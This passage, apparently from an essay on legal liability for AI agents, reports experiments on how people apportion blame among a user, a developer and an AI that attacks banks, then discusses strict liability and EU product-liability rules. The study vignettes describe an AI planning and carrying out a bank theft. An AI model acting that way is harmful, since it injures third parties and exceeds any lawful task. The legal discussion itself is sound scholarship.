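Another experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions and judged it about equally. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. When the story instead divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, the innocent user's rating for causation fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although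 the user had done the same thing.

Participants rated each party separately, so the ratings could add up to more than 100. The experiments also used only one kind of crime, and unlike jurors, people filling in an online questionnaire don't have to listen to evidence or agree on a verdict. But the experiments are good evidence that a person's apparent share in an outcome can depend on who else the story mentions. A company's lawyer might make the company's share look smaller just by describing more of the supply chain.

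### Paying for an act and determining it

Jack Nelson, a software company's lawyer and security chief, suggested to Tucker that we think of an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. That owner is at fault for being careless, but American law generally goes further with wild animals and makes the keeper pay even if he locked the cage and took every precaution. Legislators can have good reasons for such a rule even though the keeper didn't decide where the tiger would go. He chose to bring the danger into the neighbourhood, can buy insurance, and is in the best position to prevent an escape.

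A legislature may make a developer pay for harm its agent causes, whether or not the developer set the action, because the developer profits from the agent or because an injured person could never find out which of several companies was at fault. Someone who thinks designing an agent's values amounts to manipulating it could support that rule, and so could someone who thinks the agent's choice was entirely its own.

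Liability can also differ between two cases in which everyone involved did the same things. Suppose a manufacturer puts one household robot on the European market on 1 December 2026 and an identical one on 20 December. Each learns to tidy a family's computer files and, through the same unexpected combination of skills, wipes all their photographs. The earlier robot still falls under the 1985 directive, which does not list the destruction of personal data among the losses a manufacturer may have to compensate. The new directive, which covers the later robot, does. The second family may therefore have a claim that the first lacks, although the manufacturer designed both robots the same way and foresaw neither loss.
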